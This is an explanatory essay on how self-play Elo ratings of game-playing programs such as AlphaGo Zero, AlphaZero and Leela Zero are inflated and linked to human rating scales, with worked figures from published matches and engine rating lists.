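In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, posting as lightvector, considers only rating differences within about 300 points reliable, because larger ones are sums of smaller steps. He adds that a correction among KataGo's early, weak networks shifts the rating of every later one, because the scale starts from random play. If new games showed that a stretch of early training was worth 2,000 points instead of 2,050, the ratings of all the strong networks would drop by 50 points, even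 though the networks hadn't changed.

### Why no single correction factor follows

The inflation ratio depends heavily on which stretch of training is measured, even within one project, so dividing every self-play gain by about four would not reliably correct for it.

| Program and stretch | Gain on its own scale | Gain against outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, from Fan to Lee | about 1,350 | 595 | 2.3 |
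| Leela Zero, 5 May to 29 July | 847 | 310 | 2.7 |
| Leela Zero, 29 July to 25 August | 430 | 24 | 18 |
| Leela Chess Zero, networks 41350 to 42000 | 126 | 69 | 1.8 |
| Leela Chess Zero, networks 42000 to 42700 | 121 | 5 | 24 |

The AlphaGo row assumes that DeepMind's 2016 chart had AlphaGo Fan at its published rating of about 3,140. The ratios of 18 and 24 are unreliable because the gains of 24 and 5 points are within the margin of error and could be zero. They still suggest that a self-play rating can keep climbing after progress against outside opponents has nearly stopped. A correction based on a program's early training would not account for this.

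All of these cases also come from programs that were already strong. A beginner-level program that learns to capture stones will do better against almost any opponent, so inflation is probably smaller early in training. The fivefold inflation in the summer of 2018 therefore doesn't justify dividing Leela Zero's first 10,730 points by five.

Self-play ratings can also understate strength. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, a 2020 study of self-play on small boards, describes a case in 5×5 Connect Four where the training rating fell even though the network's prediction errors were shrinking. The study treats a final tournament among all finished networks as more informative than the training ratings because of self-play bias.

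Outside opponents can also bias the measurement. In *CGOS source on github*, a computer Go mailing list discussion started by Yamashita (2021), Wu described an opening sequence, the flying dagger, that can decide a match between two programs. A particular pair may enter it in as many as 30% of their games, and one program may make the same losing mistake every time. Testing that program against a fixed opponent that plays the right reply would make it look weaker than it is against other opponents.

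Coulom found an even larger effect on the Go server CGOS. He reconnected a version of his program Crazy Stone with the same network and hardware as three years earlier. It was rated 3,618, compared with 4,065 for the old version. Coulom suspected that the rating was lower because older programs of intermediate strength had disappeared from the server. They had easily beaten the weak program GNU Go and easily lost to the neural networks, which widened the rating gap between GNU Go and the networks. Without them, the networks' ratings depended directly on games against GNU Go and could not rise as high.

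People's ratings can shift in the same way. Yamashita calculated a rating of 1,578 for Ichiyo Shimizu, then the strongest woman in professional shogi. She had scored 65% in 523 games against women and 18% in 163 games against men. When he left out the games against women, her rating fell to 1,286. Because women and men rarely played each other, the women's ratings had drifted upward by almost 300 points relative to the men's.

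Ratings still depend on the pool when one program's rating is fixed as an anchor. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixed one baseline program at 1,000 points, but the ratings of unchanged programs still varied significantly with the choice of other entrants. The paper used win rates as its main measure and reported Elo only as a supplement.

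For the same reasons, Leela Zero's ratio can't be used to correct AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185. The most doubtful part of that rating is the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, and the ratios from other projects vary too much to estimate how much of the gap would remain in games against outside opponents.

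## How the Go ratings were tied to human players

DeepMind tied its Go ratings to human players through ten games between AlphaGo Fan and Fan Hui in October 2015 and five between AlphaGo Lee and Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is based on those fifteen results and a much larger number of games between programs.

### Fan Hui at 2,908

For *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo and five older programs, at five seconds per move, and rated the players with BayesElo. They anchored the scale by fixing Fan Hui's rating at 2,908, his goratings.org rating when they submitted the paper. DeepMind reused some of the resulting ratings as fixed reference points in the AlphaGo Zero paper.

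| Player | Rating in 2016 | Best rank on the Go server KGS | Fixed in the AlphaGo Zero paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on many machines (AlphaGo Fan) | 3,140 | | yes, at 3,144 |
| Fan Hui | 2,908 | | not stated |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 | | no |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 6 dan | yes |
| Zen | 1,888 | 6 dan | no |
| Pachi | 1,298 | 2 dan | yes |
| Fuego | 1,148 | | no |
| GnuGo | 431 | 5 kyu | yes |

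Fan Hui's only games in the data were against AlphaGo Fan. He lost the formal games 5–0 and the faster, informal ones 3–2. When a player has just one opponent, the best-fitting rating gap is the one that predicts their score. The combined score of 8–2 gives a gap of 400 · log₁₀(4) = 241 points, which would put AlphaGo Fan at 3,149, close to the published rating.

With only ten games, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% range for an 8–2 score runs from about 40 points below Fan Hui to about 635 above him. The estimate also depends on which games are counted. The informal games alone would put AlphaGo Fan only 70 points ahead. It won every formal game, so those games alone would set no upper limit on its lead. The two sides had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match, but DeepMind used all ten for the rating and ignored the difference in time controls.

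AlphaGo also had more time against Fan Hui than in the tournament. In the formal games each side had an hour, followed by overtime periods of 30 seconds, and the informal games used only the overtime. The rating for AlphaGo at five seconds per move is therefore based partly on games in which it had longer. This probably raises all the programs' ratings relative to people's, but it doesn't change the gaps between programs.

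Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 is also uncertain, because it depends on when someone looked at the list. In July 2015, the top players on goratings.org had ratings of around 2,700. A few months later Fan Hui was at 2,908, although he ranked only about 630th in the world, so the site must have shifted the zero point of its scale in between. This doesn't matter as long as all the human ratings come from the same version of the scale.

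A bigger problem is that professionals in different parts of the world seldom play each other. In April 2016, forum users discussed why the list ranked Iyama Yuta, who played mostly in Japan, above Lee Sedol, who had won four of their six games. They also noticed that a French amateur, Thomas Debarre, ranked at least as high as Rin Kaiho, a former Japanese champion. Fan Hui was the European champion, so his rating also depends on the few games between European and Asian players. If the list overrated Europeans, DeepMind's 2016 scale was too high by the same amount.

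### The older programs' ranks on KGS

Silver and colleagues showed the table's KGS ranks on their chart as a rough guide, but did not use them to calculate the ratings. Each rank is the highest the program had reached on the server, sometimes with a different version from the one in the tournament.

A chain of games between machines links the older programs' ratings to Fan Hui's. AlphaGo Fan won all its games against the older programs, and the single-machine version won 494 out of 495, so these results give little information about the size of the gap. Weakened versions of AlphaGo were more useful. One version without the value network, the part that estimates who is winning, lost 95% of its games to the full single-machine program and won 98% against Crazy Stone. Another, which evaluated positions with the value network alone, lost 99% of its games to the full program and won only 74% against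 Crazy Stone.

DeepMind also gave some of the older programs four handicap stones. With them, Crazy Stone won 23% of its games against the single-machine AlphaGo, and its fitted rating was 597 Elo points higher than without them. Because White kept its 7.5 points, the four stones amounted to only three free moves, worth about 200 Elo points each.

Ranks on the KGS server offer a check on this part of the scale. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan rank there with about 230 points. Crazy Stone and Pachi were four ranks apart, which should mean a gap of about 920 points, but the tournament put them only 631 apart. The comparison shows no sign of inflation, though differences in hardware or program versions could explain the smaller gap.

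Before his own match against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol thought he could give the program one or two handicap stones, judging by its games against Fan Hui. His rating was then about 3,500, which was 360 points above AlphaGo Fan's. At 200 points per stone, that is a little under two stones, so his opinion fits DeepMind's scale quite well.

### Lee Sedol's five games

Silver and colleagues don't say whether they fixed Lee Sedol's rating, or at what value, when they added his match to the data for the AlphaGo Zero paper.

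The rating fit almost certainly either fixed Lee Sedol's rating or included other games that determined it. If a player has only one opponent and no fixed rating, the fit can give that player whatever rating matches the score, and the games have almost no effect on anyone else's rating. Lee Sedol's win could therefore lower AlphaGo's rating only if his own rating was tied to the human scale.

AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points. If Lee Sedol's rating was about 3,500, AlphaGo Lee's would be about 3,740, and its published rating is 3,739. This makes the published figure plausible, but DeepMind does not describe calculating it this way, and agreement within one or two points must be partly luck because 3,500 is a rounded value.

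The same calculation explains the gap between the two programs. Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were about 590 points apart on the human list, and each lost to his version of AlphaGo by the same proportion, so the human results alone put the programs about 590 points apart. The published gap is 595, much smaller than the gap implied by DeepMind's earlier self-play rating of 4,500.

This number is harder to explain if the fit included games between the two programs. Under the Elo formula, a game contributes information about a rating gap in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the stronger player's expected score. The five games in Seoul, at 80%, contribute 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.8. A game between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Fan, at 97%, contributes about 0.03. If the two programs played more than about 26 games, those games would outweigh the Seoul match.

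If AlphaGo Lee had won all 100 of 100 games against AlphaGo Fan, the best fit (leaving aside BayesElo's prior) would have put it at about 4,000, with AlphaGo Fan fixed at 3,144 and Lee Sedol at 3,500. Its actual rating of 3,739 suggests that the programs played few games or that AlphaGo Fan won some of them. DeepMind could also have given the human match extra weight, but the paper doesn't mention this. DeepMind has not published the number of games or their results, which would settle the question.

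Five games are too few to rate AlphaGo Lee precisely, whatever the method. The 95% range for a 4–1 score runs from about 160 points below Lee Sedol to about 920 above him, or a rating of 3,340 to 4,420. If Lee Sedol had won a second game, AlphaGo's estimated lead would have been 70 points instead of 241, and if he had lost all five, there would have been no upper limit. An error in AlphaGo Lee's rating can also carry over to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because their ratings depend on their gaps to the older programs.

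AlphaGo's rating on goratings.org similarly depended on Lee Sedol's, rising whenever his did. *AlphaGo now world's No. 1 Go player* (Ma, 2016) reported in July that the program had overtaken Ke Jie at the top of the list, although it had not played a public game since March. The list still supports DeepMind's rough placement of AlphaGo Lee, since both put it close to the best human of the time.

### From AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero

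AlphaGo Zero's published evaluation includes no games against people, so its rating is tied to the human scale only through other versions of AlphaGo. DeepMind reports two long matches against those versions.

The three-day AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 at the Seoul time controls, which supports a lead of at least about 600 points at 95% confidence. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 under the same conditions, which gives a lead of 363 points, with a 95% range of roughly 255 to 490. The 327-point lead in the five-second tournament is well within that range.

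AlphaGo Master also played people, and these games provide a second link between human players and AlphaGo Zero. Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals around the end of 2016 and beat Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen in May 2017. DeepMind did not mention using either result to calculate the ratings.

| Match | Score | Lead implied by the score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan against Fan Hui | 8–2 | 241 | −40 to 635 |
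| AlphaGo Lee against Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 241 | −160 to 920 |
| AlphaGo Master against professionals | 63–0 | no finite value | at least 525 |
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days) against AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 | no finite value | at least 600 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) against AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | 363 | 255 to 490 |

If we treat Master's 63 wins as one match, they support a lead of at least about 525 points over the typical professional it met. At that lead, Master would have lost about one game in 21 on average and had only a 5% chance of winning all 63.

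The published ratings put Master much higher, at 4,858, or about 1,360 points above Lee Sedol. The winning streak is consistent with this rating, but also with lower ones. Master would win all 63 games about 98% of the time with a 1,360-point lead, and about 82% of the time with a 1,000-point lead. Adding the 60–0 result to DeepMind's data would therefore have done little to test Master's rating.

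Most of these wins came in fast online games, where professionals had little time to check their calculations. Fast play probably weakens people more than it weakens the program, so Master's lead may have been smaller in slow games. The three games against Ke Jie were slow, but three wins are very little evidence on their own. Even if Ke Jie had been about 95 Elo points stronger than Master, he would have had a 5% chance of losing all three.

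DeepMind might have been able to test AlphaGo Zero against Ke Jie directly. *Nature* received the AlphaGo Zero paper on 7 April 2017, more than six weeks before the match in Wuzhen, but DeepMind entered Master instead. A smaller test, a few dozen games between AlphaGo Zero's raw network, playing without search, and a player of Fan Hui's strength, could also have roughly checked the scale. The network is rated 3,055, which is 147 points above Fan Hui's 2,908, so it should score about 70% against such a player if the scale is right.

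### The 1,500-point lead

Lipton and Regan (2017), in *Truth From Zero?*, put AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 more than 1,500 points above those of the best human players. They treat this lead as a measure of how great the achievement was, and they find it all the more remarkable because further Elo gains become multiplicatively harder.

Much smaller leads are exceptional among professionals. Coulom, posting on a Go forum as Rémi (2015), remarked that Lee Changho was 156 points ahead of the second-ranked player in 1996, which corresponds to an expected score of 71%. A top professional is predicted to win one game in 5,600 against AlphaGo Zero, so one who played it once a week would wait more than a century, on average, for a win.

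Lipton and Regan's argument about difficulty is right when the opponent stays the same. To gain another 200 points against the best humans, a program has to cut its losses to them by about two thirds. But AlphaGo Zero's lead over them is the sum of AlphaGo Lee's lead over Lee Sedol, Master's lead over AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master, rather than a result of its own games against humans. No program had to hold a professional to one win in thousands of games to get its rating.

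A commenter on the post, gwern, objected to comparing the leads in Go and shogi. DeepMind had trained its programs with very different amounts of computation, and he recalled that AlphaGo Zero was still improving at the end of its long training run. If so, the size of the lead depends partly on when DeepMind stopped training. This is a good reason not to use the lead to compare games, but it doesn't show that the figure for the lead is wrong.

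Master's games against people support a more cautious estimate. Adding AlphaGo Zero's 363-point lead over Master to Master's lead of at least 525 over the professionals gives about 890 points, or one loss in roughly 170 games. This still assumes that the two leads can be added, and AlphaGo Zero and Master are closely related programs. If the 363 points were inflated by a factor of two to five, as in most of the cases measured in other projects, AlphaGo Zero would be at least 600 to 700 points above the professionals. The three-day version's match against AlphaGo Lee gives a similar figure. It puts that version at least 600 points above AlphaGo Lee, which was probably about 240 points above Lee Sedol.

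These are minimum estimates, and they depend heavily on how many games the programs played. If Master had won 600 games in a row instead of 60, the minimum would be about 400 points higher, even with the same program. The true lead could well be 1,500 points, but about 600 of those points have no support from games against people and depend mostly on the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master. To rule out a lead as small as 890 points, AlphaGo Zero would have to win about 500 games in a row against top professionals.

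A 1,500-point lead also leaves almost no room for occasional failures. AlphaGo Lee's only loss in Seoul came after it misjudged an unexpected move by Lee Sedol and followed it with a series of poor moves. If AlphaGo Zero lost one game in a thousand against professionals in this way, its lead over them could not exceed 1,200 points, even if it won all the others. Games against Master might not reveal such a weakness, since two programs with the same design may misjudge the same positions.

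## How the chess and shogi ratings were tied to human players

AlphaZero's chess and shogi ratings aren't based on any games against people, so they lack even the limited link to human players that AlphaGo's ratings have through Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They depend on the ratings of Stockfish 8 and Elmo, which Silver and colleagues fixed at "publicly available values". The only reference they give for these values is the AlphaGo Zero paper, which has no ratings for chess or shogi programs, so readers can't check which rating lists the values came from.

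Stockfish's rating probably comes from one of the lists that volunteers compile by playing chess programs, or engines, against each other. Ratings on these lists resemble FIDE ratings partly because volunteers once adjusted them to match results against people, which was possible while people could still beat the best engines. The top engine ratings have since risen by around 1,000 points, almost entirely through games between engines.

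### How engine lists got their human scale

SSDF, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, made the best-documented attempt at calibration. In *Chess Tiger*, a post on a computer chess forum, Laight (1999) asked whether the program of that name could deserve its SSDF rating of 2,696, when only 11 people had a higher FIDE rating. He quoted SSDF's explanation that its members had played several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments, and had used the results to set the level of the whole list. They aimed to match the Swedish national scale, which they put about 50 points below the American one. The ratings also agreed fairly well with results from Aegon, a yearly Dutch tournament between people and programs. But SSDF acknowledged that meaningful games against people were getting harder to arrange as programs improved.

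Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, objected that if monkeys played only other monkeys, some of them could easily have ratings over 2,800. Laight answered that SSDF's computers had played people, so the two rating pools were connected. The disagreement was about whether a few hundred games, many of them against older programs, were enough to connect them.

SSDF had to keep correcting its scale. The Chessprogramming wiki lists these changes:

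| Year | Change to the level of the list (points) |
|---|---|
| 1985 | −49, then −23 |
| 1986 | −17 to −22 |
| 1987 | about −3 |
| 1988 | about −18 |
| 1989 | about −70 |
| 2000 | −100 |

All seven changes lowered the ratings, by about 280 points in total. Better data may explain some of the early changes. SSDF made the last one because ratings at the top of the list were too high compared with those of human players, as one would expect if games between computers exaggerate rating differences. The programs came from different authors, so this can happen even without self-play.

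Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that lowering every rating would not solve the problem, because the top programs were rated too high and the bottom ones too low. He thought this happened because the programs shared the same main strengths, such as short-range tactics and tuned opening books, so a program slightly better at tactics would beat its rivals more consistently than it would beat people. If he was right, subtracting 100 points made the weakest programs' ratings less accurate.

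Results against people fit his argument. ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans*, written when engines still entered human tournaments, reports that the strongest computers did progressively worse than expected against people as their rating lead grew beyond 100 points, but better than expected against players rated above 2,600. In both cases, the computer's score depended less on its opponent's rating than the Elo formula predicts.

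Most direct evidence from this period is about programs of ordinary grandmaster strength. In July 2000, Chris Carson posted a collection of games between people and programs running on home computers. In 168 of them, the programs scored 64.3% against people with an average rating of 2,419. A single program rated 2,542 would be expected to get the same result.

The wiki's list of corrections stops in 2000, but the ratings kept rising. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) is based on 162,991 games by 435 computers, and its testers had just rated Komodo 12.1 at 3,177 on a dedicated chess computer. A long chain of games between machines connects that rating to the people who played in Swedish tournaments.

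### What an engine rating of 3,600 means for a person

CCRL, the list that AlwaysHasIt used to estimate Leela Chess Zero's strength, has separate ratings for different time controls. In *Real engine ELO*, De Billoëz (2026) pointed out that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3,800 in blitz and 3,600 in rapid games, and concluded that at least one of the ratings must be wrong. John Kominek, who runs his own engine tests, replied that the lists are two unconnected pools, and each can be accurate for its own players. Faster games contain more mistakes, so the gaps between engines are wider.

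These ratings are 718 and 918 points above Magnus Carlsen's record of 2,882. If the engine and FIDE scales matched, Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.6 points in 100 games against the rapid version and 0.5 against the blitz version.

Engine testers disagree about whether the scales do match. A poster in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* used this rule of thumb:

FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840

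The two scales agree at 2,800, and above that, 100 points on CCRL equal only 70 on the human scale. With this conversion, Stockfish's rapid rating of 3,600 becomes 3,360, and Carlsen's expected score against it rises from 1.6% to about 6%. The same poster called extrapolation beyond the range of the data useless, so these figures are only an illustration.

Others think CCRL ratings are too low by human standards. In *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019), the user jorose said that equating 2,800 on CCRL with 2,800 FIDE was conservative, and Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and co-developer of the engine Komodo, agreed. jorose added that the answer depends on the computer. He would bet on Carlsen against the engine Minic running on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, but on Minic if it ran on the hardware used in engine championships.

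Even the choice of rating software makes a large difference. Kaufman's *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* compares CCRL with CEGT, another engine list. The two nearly agree around 3,500, but CCRL rates engines of strong amateur level about 200 to 250 points higher. Kaufman attributed the gap to the lists' different rating programs, BayesElo for CCRL and Ordo for CEGT. The lists therefore disagree most at levels where games against people could still help show which is more realistic.

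Ratings from BayesElo also depend on its setting for how common draws are. In *CCRL question re bayeselo* (2023), forum users discussed two values for this setting, 97.3 and 117.9, which imply that equal players draw about 27% or 33% of their games. Top engines now draw far more often than that. Kaufman expected that updating the setting would spread CCRL's ratings out significantly without any change in the engines themselves.

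The best engines are clearly stronger than the best people, but the size of their lead is uncertain by hundreds of points. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and engines have improved greatly since then. For shogi, Silver and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the strongest programs, including Elmo, had only recently defeated human champions.

### AlphaZero's matches, and what draws do to the scale

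A year after AlphaZero had won 28 games and drawn 72 against Stockfish, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported a rematch of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost 6. That is 574.5 points out of 1,000, so its lead was

400 · log₁₀(574.5 / 425.5) ≈ 52 Elo points

This is about half the 100-point lead from the first match. If the games are independent, the margin of error is about 33 points for the first match and 8 for the second, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

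A lead of 52 points sounds small for a program that won 26 games for every one it lost. The reason is that a draw gives each side half a point, however much stronger one of them is. If the weaker player can hold a draw in a fraction d of the games, the stronger player's score can't exceed 1 − d/2, and the rating gap can't exceed

400 · log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

The last column of the table gives this limit for each match.

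| AlphaZero's match | Wins, draws, losses | Score | Lead (Elo) | Largest possible lead with that share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2017 | 28, 72, 0 | 64.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Stockfish, 2017, from 12 common openings | 290, 886, 24 | 61.1% | 78 | 93 |
| Stockfish, 2018 | 155, 839, 6 | 57.5% | 52 | 56 |
| Elmo (shogi), 2017 | 90, 2, 8 | 91.0% | 402 | 798 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version (Go), 2017 | 60, 0, 40 | 60.0% | 70 | no limit |

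In the 2018 match, AlphaZero would have gained only about four more rating points if it had won all six of the games it lost. To gain many more, it would have had to turn draws into wins, and Silver and colleagues note that many people believe perfect play in chess leads to a draw. Draws are rare in shogi, where AlphaZero's lead over Elmo was four times its lead over Stockfish in the same year. The same improvement in play can produce very different rating gains in different games, so this doesn't mean AlphaZero was four times as far ahead in skill. For the same reason, the height or slope of a chess curve can't be compared with that of a shogi or Go curve.

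Kominek found that draws can distort comparisons even within chess. He tested several versions of Stockfish, repeatedly doubling the number of positions they searched per move. Up to about 262,000 positions, all the versions played each other. Beyond that, each version played only itself with different search budgets. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4,000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1, which evaluate positions with a small neural network, levelled off near 3,600. Yet Kominek had no doubt that Stockfish 15.1 would easily beat Stockfish 10 with the same search budget. The newer versions' ratings were held down because they could always draw from some of the test openings, even against an opponent that searched much further.

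AlphaZero's shogi lead also varied with thinking time. Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote YaneuraOu, the search program that Elmo used, noted that AlphaZero's training curve levelled off at most 100 to 200 points above Elmo, while the match result implies a lead of 402 points. The curve comes from games at one second per move and the match used one minute per move, and AlphaZero gained more from the extra time than Elmo did. Isozaki expected other shogi programs to close the gap in a year or two.

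### The dispute over the match conditions

Many chess players and programmers thought that the 2017 match had been unfair to Stockfish. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published a long comment by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who called the results "not particularly meaningful" on their own. He had several objections:

- Both programs had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's authors had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend longer on them, which it could not do here.
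- Its hash table, the memory where it stores positions it has already searched, was only 1 GB.
- It ran with 64 search threads, far more than anyone had properly tested.
- The version was a year old.

The 1 GB memory limit was severe. Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second, or about 4.2 billion in a minute, which left only a quarter of a byte for each. Many of those positions were repeats, but the table must still have overwritten useful results constantly.

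Other critics objected that Stockfish had no opening book, a stored collection of good opening moves. The ten example games in the preprint suggest this mattered. In three of them, the same position arose after AlphaZero's 11th move as White, and two of these games were still identical after its 16th. AlphaZero won all three, and a book could have steered Stockfish away from this line. The repetition also means the 100 games contained less information than 100 independent ones, so the 33-point margin of error is too small.

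AlphaZero played the match on four TPUs, which did far more arithmetic than Stockfish's processors, so the hardware was unequal. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, told Doggers that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish was running on what would be his laptop. That mixes up training and play, because AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs only to generate its training games. Stockfish also had 64 threads, which a laptop would not have had.

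The 2018 paper answered most of these objections with new matches:

| Objection to the 2017 match | What DeepMind did in 2018 |
|---|---|
| One minute for every move | Three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| 1 GB of hash memory | 32 GB |
| 64 little-tested threads | 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC engine championship |
| Year-old Stockfish | An extra match against the development version of 13 January 2018 |
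| No opening book | Extra matches with a strong book, and from TCEC's opening positions |
| Unequal hardware | Still unequal, but also matches in which AlphaZero had less time |

AlphaZero beat both the newer Stockfish and the version with an opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games with White. AlphaZero also played some random opening moves in that match to avoid repeating games, and Silver and colleagues say this caused some of its losses.

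AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish fell from 100 Elo points to 52, which suggests that the critics were partly right that the 2017 conditions had weakened Stockfish. But DeepMind had also retrained AlphaZero in the meantime. Longer thinking time probably also makes draws more common, which would shrink the lead even if neither program had been at a disadvantage.

Silver and colleagues point out that Stockfish can't use TPUs and that AlphaZero's design suits them much better than ordinary processors, so no test can make the hardware fully equal. The best available substitute is the matches with unequal thinking time. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero. A hardware advantage would therefore have to be worth more than a tenfold difference in thinking time to explain AlphaZero's wins.

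In shogi, critics raised the same objection about memory and questioned the preprint's settings for Elmo, in which DeepMind had switched off the rule that lets a player whose king has crossed the board claim a win on points. In the 2018 match, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, almost the same as before, so the disputed conditions seem to have made little difference. AlphaZero still won 46% of games when it had only a hundredth of Elmo's time.

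AlphaZero's disputed margin over Stockfish was partly out of date by the end of 2018. Kaufman thought AlphaZero would probably lose to the newest version, Stockfish 10, under championship conditions. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody outside the company could test this.

AlphaZero was stronger than the best human players whichever side was right about the fairness of the match. Stockfish 8 was rated roughly 3,400 on CCRL, which the cautious rule of thumb converts to 3,220 FIDE, about 340 points above Carlsen's record. A player as strong as Carlsen at his peak would have scored about 12% against Stockfish. AlphaZero scored 57% even under the improved conditions, so the remaining unfairness would have to be worth nearly 400 Elo points for AlphaZero to have been no stronger than Carlsen. Romstad himself wrote that both programs "display super-human chess playing abilities", and Maxime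 Vachier-Lagrave, another top grandmaster, said he wouldn't even dream of winning one game against Stockfish.

The argument assumes that a program that beats Stockfish would also beat people. Neither AlphaZero paper includes a game against a person, so the published matches would not have revealed a weakness that people could exploit but Stockfish could not. Such a weakness would have to be very large to cancel a lead of several hundred Elo points.

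### Rating newer systems against engines

Researchers still rate new chess-playing systems against engines. These systems include language models, most of which are much weaker than AlphaZero. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) first tested more than 50 language models against an opponent that chose its moves at random, then estimated Elo ratings for the strongest by playing them against an engine with adjustable skill levels. Using adjustable levels avoids the huge rating gaps that make a strong engine useless for measuring a weak player. But the estimates can only be as accurate as the ratings of the engine's levels, and a deliberately weakened engine may make different mistakes from a human beginner.

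The Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list based on controlled engine matches, uses bots on Lichess to connect its scale to a widely known one. Its current approximation is

Lichess rating ≈ index rating / 1.8225 + 987

A 400-point gap on the index, which predicts a 91% score, therefore shrinks to about 220 points on Lichess, which predicts 78%. Tomic had described the same kind of stretching 26 years earlier. The formula converts only to Lichess ratings, and getting from those to FIDE ratings would take another conversion.

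A Lichess rating also depends on whether the opponents are people or other bots. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The network played without looking ahead, and its Lichess blitz rating was 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against bots. These ratings can't be on the same scale, because a gap that large would mean a 97% score for the higher-rated player, and both ratings belong to the same network.

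Ruoss and colleagues suggested three possible causes. People tend to resign when they are losing badly, while bots play on, and the network sometimes failed to finish off a won game. Bots may also punish its occasional tactical errors more severely than people do. Finally, people and bots on Lichess seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.

Ordinary engines can also be underrated on Lichess. A poster in *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* reported that the engine Zahak was rated about 2,400 there and 3,270 on CCRL, even though it had more processors on Lichess. Most Stockfish bots were rated around 2,600, below many grandmasters who would have almost no chance against them. Using these bots as anchors for a new system would make it look far weaker against people than it is.

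## Other ways to place a self-play system against humans

Developers can compare a system with humans directly, rather than through a chain of programs, by letting people play it in the rating pool or in separate matches. They can use handicaps when the gap is too wide for even games. In games small enough to solve, perfect play provides a fixed reference point that depends on neither people nor existing programs. Researchers have also trained opponents to find a program's weaknesses, with results that no rating had predicted.

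### People inside the rating pool

DeepMind rated agents, bots and people in a single pool for a team video game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents on Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooter Quake III Arena in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The agents learned by playing with and against each other, a broader form of self-play. To evaluate them, the researchers drew random teams from saved versions of the agents, the game's built-in bots and 40 people with experience of such games. They then fitted Elo ratings to the results, with one of the bots fixed at 1,000 points.

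To get individual ratings out of team games, they assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings:

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_blue − R_red)/400))

where R_blue and R_red are those sums. Two players who are each 100 points above their opponents have a 200-point lead as a team and should win 76% of their games.

The agents finished well above the people. Two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only about 5% of the time. By the Elo formula, that win rate puts a person about 510 points below an agent. Two people would be 1,020 points below two agents and win one game in 360, but this figure again comes from adding differences, here across teammates instead of checkpoints.

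Each person played only seven of these games, too few for a reliable individual rating. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore rated people in two groups, a strong group made up of the best-performing 20% (eight of 40) and everyone else. Choosing the strong group by its results probably overstates its skill a little, since some of its members were lucky, so the comparison may understate the agents' lead over it. A more serious limit is that the players were experienced but not professionals.

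In a second experiment, two professional game testers, who could talk to each other, played repeatedly against the same two agents. After six hours on a single fixed map, they were winning consistently because they had worked out the agents' preferred routes and avoided them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. That score corresponds to a lead of about 160 Elo points for the agents as a team, far less than the 1,020 from the tournament. The testers' skill, practice and communication could all explain the difference.

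OpenAI computed the skill curve for OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, in the more usual way, mainly from games against versions of the program and a set of reference agents. The program played humans in separate matches, most famously beating the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019, but two games provide very little evidence about the size of a rating gap.

A much larger pool of human players was available for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent purely by self-play and entered one fixed version on the game's public ladder for two months. They then recalculated the ratings of all 14,616 players from the 173,776 ranked games in that period.

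The agent came first, with an Elo lead of 137 to 156 points over the next player, depending on the settings. The direct results match this lead quite well. The table also shows the lead that each score implies.

| Human opponents | Games | Agent's score | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people in its ladder games | 1,069 | 82.0% | 264 |
| People rated 100 or more on the site's own scale | 158 | 69.6% | 144 |
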